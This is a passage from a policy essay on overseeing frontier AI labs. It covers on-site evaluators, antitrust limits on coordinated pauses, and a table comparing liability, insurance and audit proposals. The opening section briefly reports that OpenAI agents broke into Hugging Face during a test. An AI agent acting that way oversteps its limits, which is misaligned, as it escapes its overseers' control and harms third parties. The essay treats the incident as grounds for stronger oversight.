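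### Evaluators inside the laboratory

An audit just before release may come too late. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test, so a check on finished products would have missed the break-in. Outside testers have also had little time. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups only days to evaluate new models, down from several months.

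The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September 2026 are supposed to work inside the companies. There, they could follow a model through training, see how the company uses it internally, and compare what the company publishes with what its own researchers say. That comparison would make it harder for a developer to keep an awkward result private. Working inside the company would also make unannounced checks easier.

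Other industries have long had inspectors on site. The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two inspectors at each operating nuclear power plant. They work for the government and can enter the control room without an appointment.

Inspectors who share an office with the staff they oversee may come to adopt the staff's views. In 2014 journalists published recordings that Carmen Segarra, a former examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, had secretly made while overseeing Goldman Sachs. Some of her colleagues seemed reluctant to challenge the bank in the recordings. The nuclear commission tries to keep its inspectors independent by moving them to another plant after at most seven years. AI laboratories could similarly rotate evaluators, and a common fund could pay them, as one paid the auditors in Gujarat.

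Independent evaluators would still have no power to stop anything. If an evaluator thinks a training run is dangerous and the laboratory disagrees, a voluntary arrangement lets the laboratory decide, and the laboratory can also end the arrangement. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause when the pledge became inconvenient, and the outside auditors in the White House accord have no legal force either. Evaluators would be more useful if they could warn a regulator directly and the laboratory could not dismiss them for doing so.

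Oversight could reasonably start without legal powers, because nobody has much experience of evaluating frontier models from the inside and a law written too early might require the wrong checks. A year or two of voluntary work could show what evaluators need to see. This argument doesn't justify relying on promises indefinitely, so the voluntary period would need a deadline.

### May competitors agree to be careful?

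A laboratory that finds something alarming might pause if its rivals did too, but asking them to pause could be illegal. US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement between OpenAI and Google to delay their next models could look like any other agreement to restrict output. Serious violations are crimes, and private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses.

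Companies that agree not to compete can break US antitrust law even if they mean well. An American association of engineers forbade its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978. It held that companies can't justify such an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful, which is nearly the same claim that safety-first advocates make about the AI race.

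Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points out that fear of a lawsuit can keep laboratories from useful cooperation even if they would win the case. In 2024, Anthropic asked American regulators to explain what kinds of safety cooperation the law allows. That December, the two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, published in 2000, so companies had even less guidance.

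The legal risk depends on what the laboratories want to do together. Felstead's options include testing one another's models, sharing accident reports, sharing computing power for safety work, and agreeing to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold. Some of this already happens. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and in March of that year the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members also include Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, announced an agreement to share safety information. A joint pause is the most useful option in a close race, but also the hardest to defend in court. Unlike testing models or sharing safety information, it takes something away from customers, at least for a while.

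*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, describes how AI developers could pause work together. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops some of its work, and the others stop similar work once they hear about the failure. They all resume only after putting adequate precautions in place. Developers could do this voluntarily or by contract, they could all hire the same auditor to tell them when to stop, or a law could require them to stop. A legal requirement would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because each company would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with its rivals.

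Short of that, Felstead suggests clearer guidance from regulators and new legislation modelled on existing protections for joint research and information sharing. Under one American law, companies that notify the government of a joint research project can limit antitrust damages to the actual losses they cause, instead of three times that amount. A 2015 law gave companies some protection from antitrust claims when they shared information about cyberattacks. A similar law for AI could cover reports of accidents and dangerous abilities, but not prices or ordinary release dates.

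Accelerationists have a historical reason to be suspicious of cooperation between competitors. In 1969 the American government accused the major carmakers of using a joint research programme on pollution controls to delay them. The companies had agreed to share their patents on the equipment, and the government said they had also agreed not to compete in developing or installing it. They settled the case without admitting guilt. If the government was right, competition might have produced cleaner cars sooner.

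A law could reduce this risk by requiring laboratories to publish their agreements and by letting the protection expire unless a regulator renews it. The law should also limit what laboratories share. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams often took more risks when they knew how close their rivals were, so exchanging accident reports is probably safer than exchanging details of each laboratory's progress.

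### Who pays, who checks and who can stop?

The proposals differ most clearly on who pays for harm to outsiders, who chooses the auditor, and what happens before an irreversible step.

| Proposal | Who pays for harm to outsiders? | Who chooses the auditor? | What happens before an irreversible step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive acceleration | Users, developers or owners of hacked equipment, if Buterin's liability rules apply | No one in particular, since anyone can inspect open designs | Nothing, unless governments adopt the soft pause |
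| Regulatory markets | Whoever existing law makes liable | The developer, from a list the government has licensed | The private regulator can object if the government's target covers the risk |
| Strict liability with compulsory insurance | The developer and its insurer, up to what they can pay | The insurer | The insurer can refuse cover |
| Embedded evaluators | Whoever existing law makes liable | The laboratory, unless a law gives the choice to someone else | The evaluator can warn, but the laboratory decides |
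| Protected safety agreements | Whoever existing law makes liable | The laboratories, perhaps jointly | The laboratories pause together if their agreement requires it |

Only liability makes the developer pay for damage, so the other proposals depend on it. An insurer is also better placed than a developer to choose the auditor, because a lenient report could cost the insurer money. But an insurer that has covered a laboratory for $1 billion loses the same amount whether an accident does $1 billion or $1 trillion of damage, so it has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond the policy's limit.

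Someone other than the developer needs the power to block irreversible steps in advance. That could be a regulator acting on warnings from embedded evaluators, with antitrust protection so that other laboratories could hear the warning and stop too. These measures are fairly compatible, and most competition between firms could continue, since a developer would have to stop only in the rare cases that worried the regulator. Verdon would still object that the regulator might start to intervene in more cases.

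Armies are harder to oversee. Buterin thinks they are the most likely source of a catastrophe from superintelligence, and he expects any government that passes a safety rule to exempt its own military. A military laboratory needs no customers, can't easily buy insurance and may refuse to admit evaluators. The soft pause is the only one of these proposals designed to stop military laboratories along with everyone else, and it would work only if governments agreed to put the locks in their own chips.
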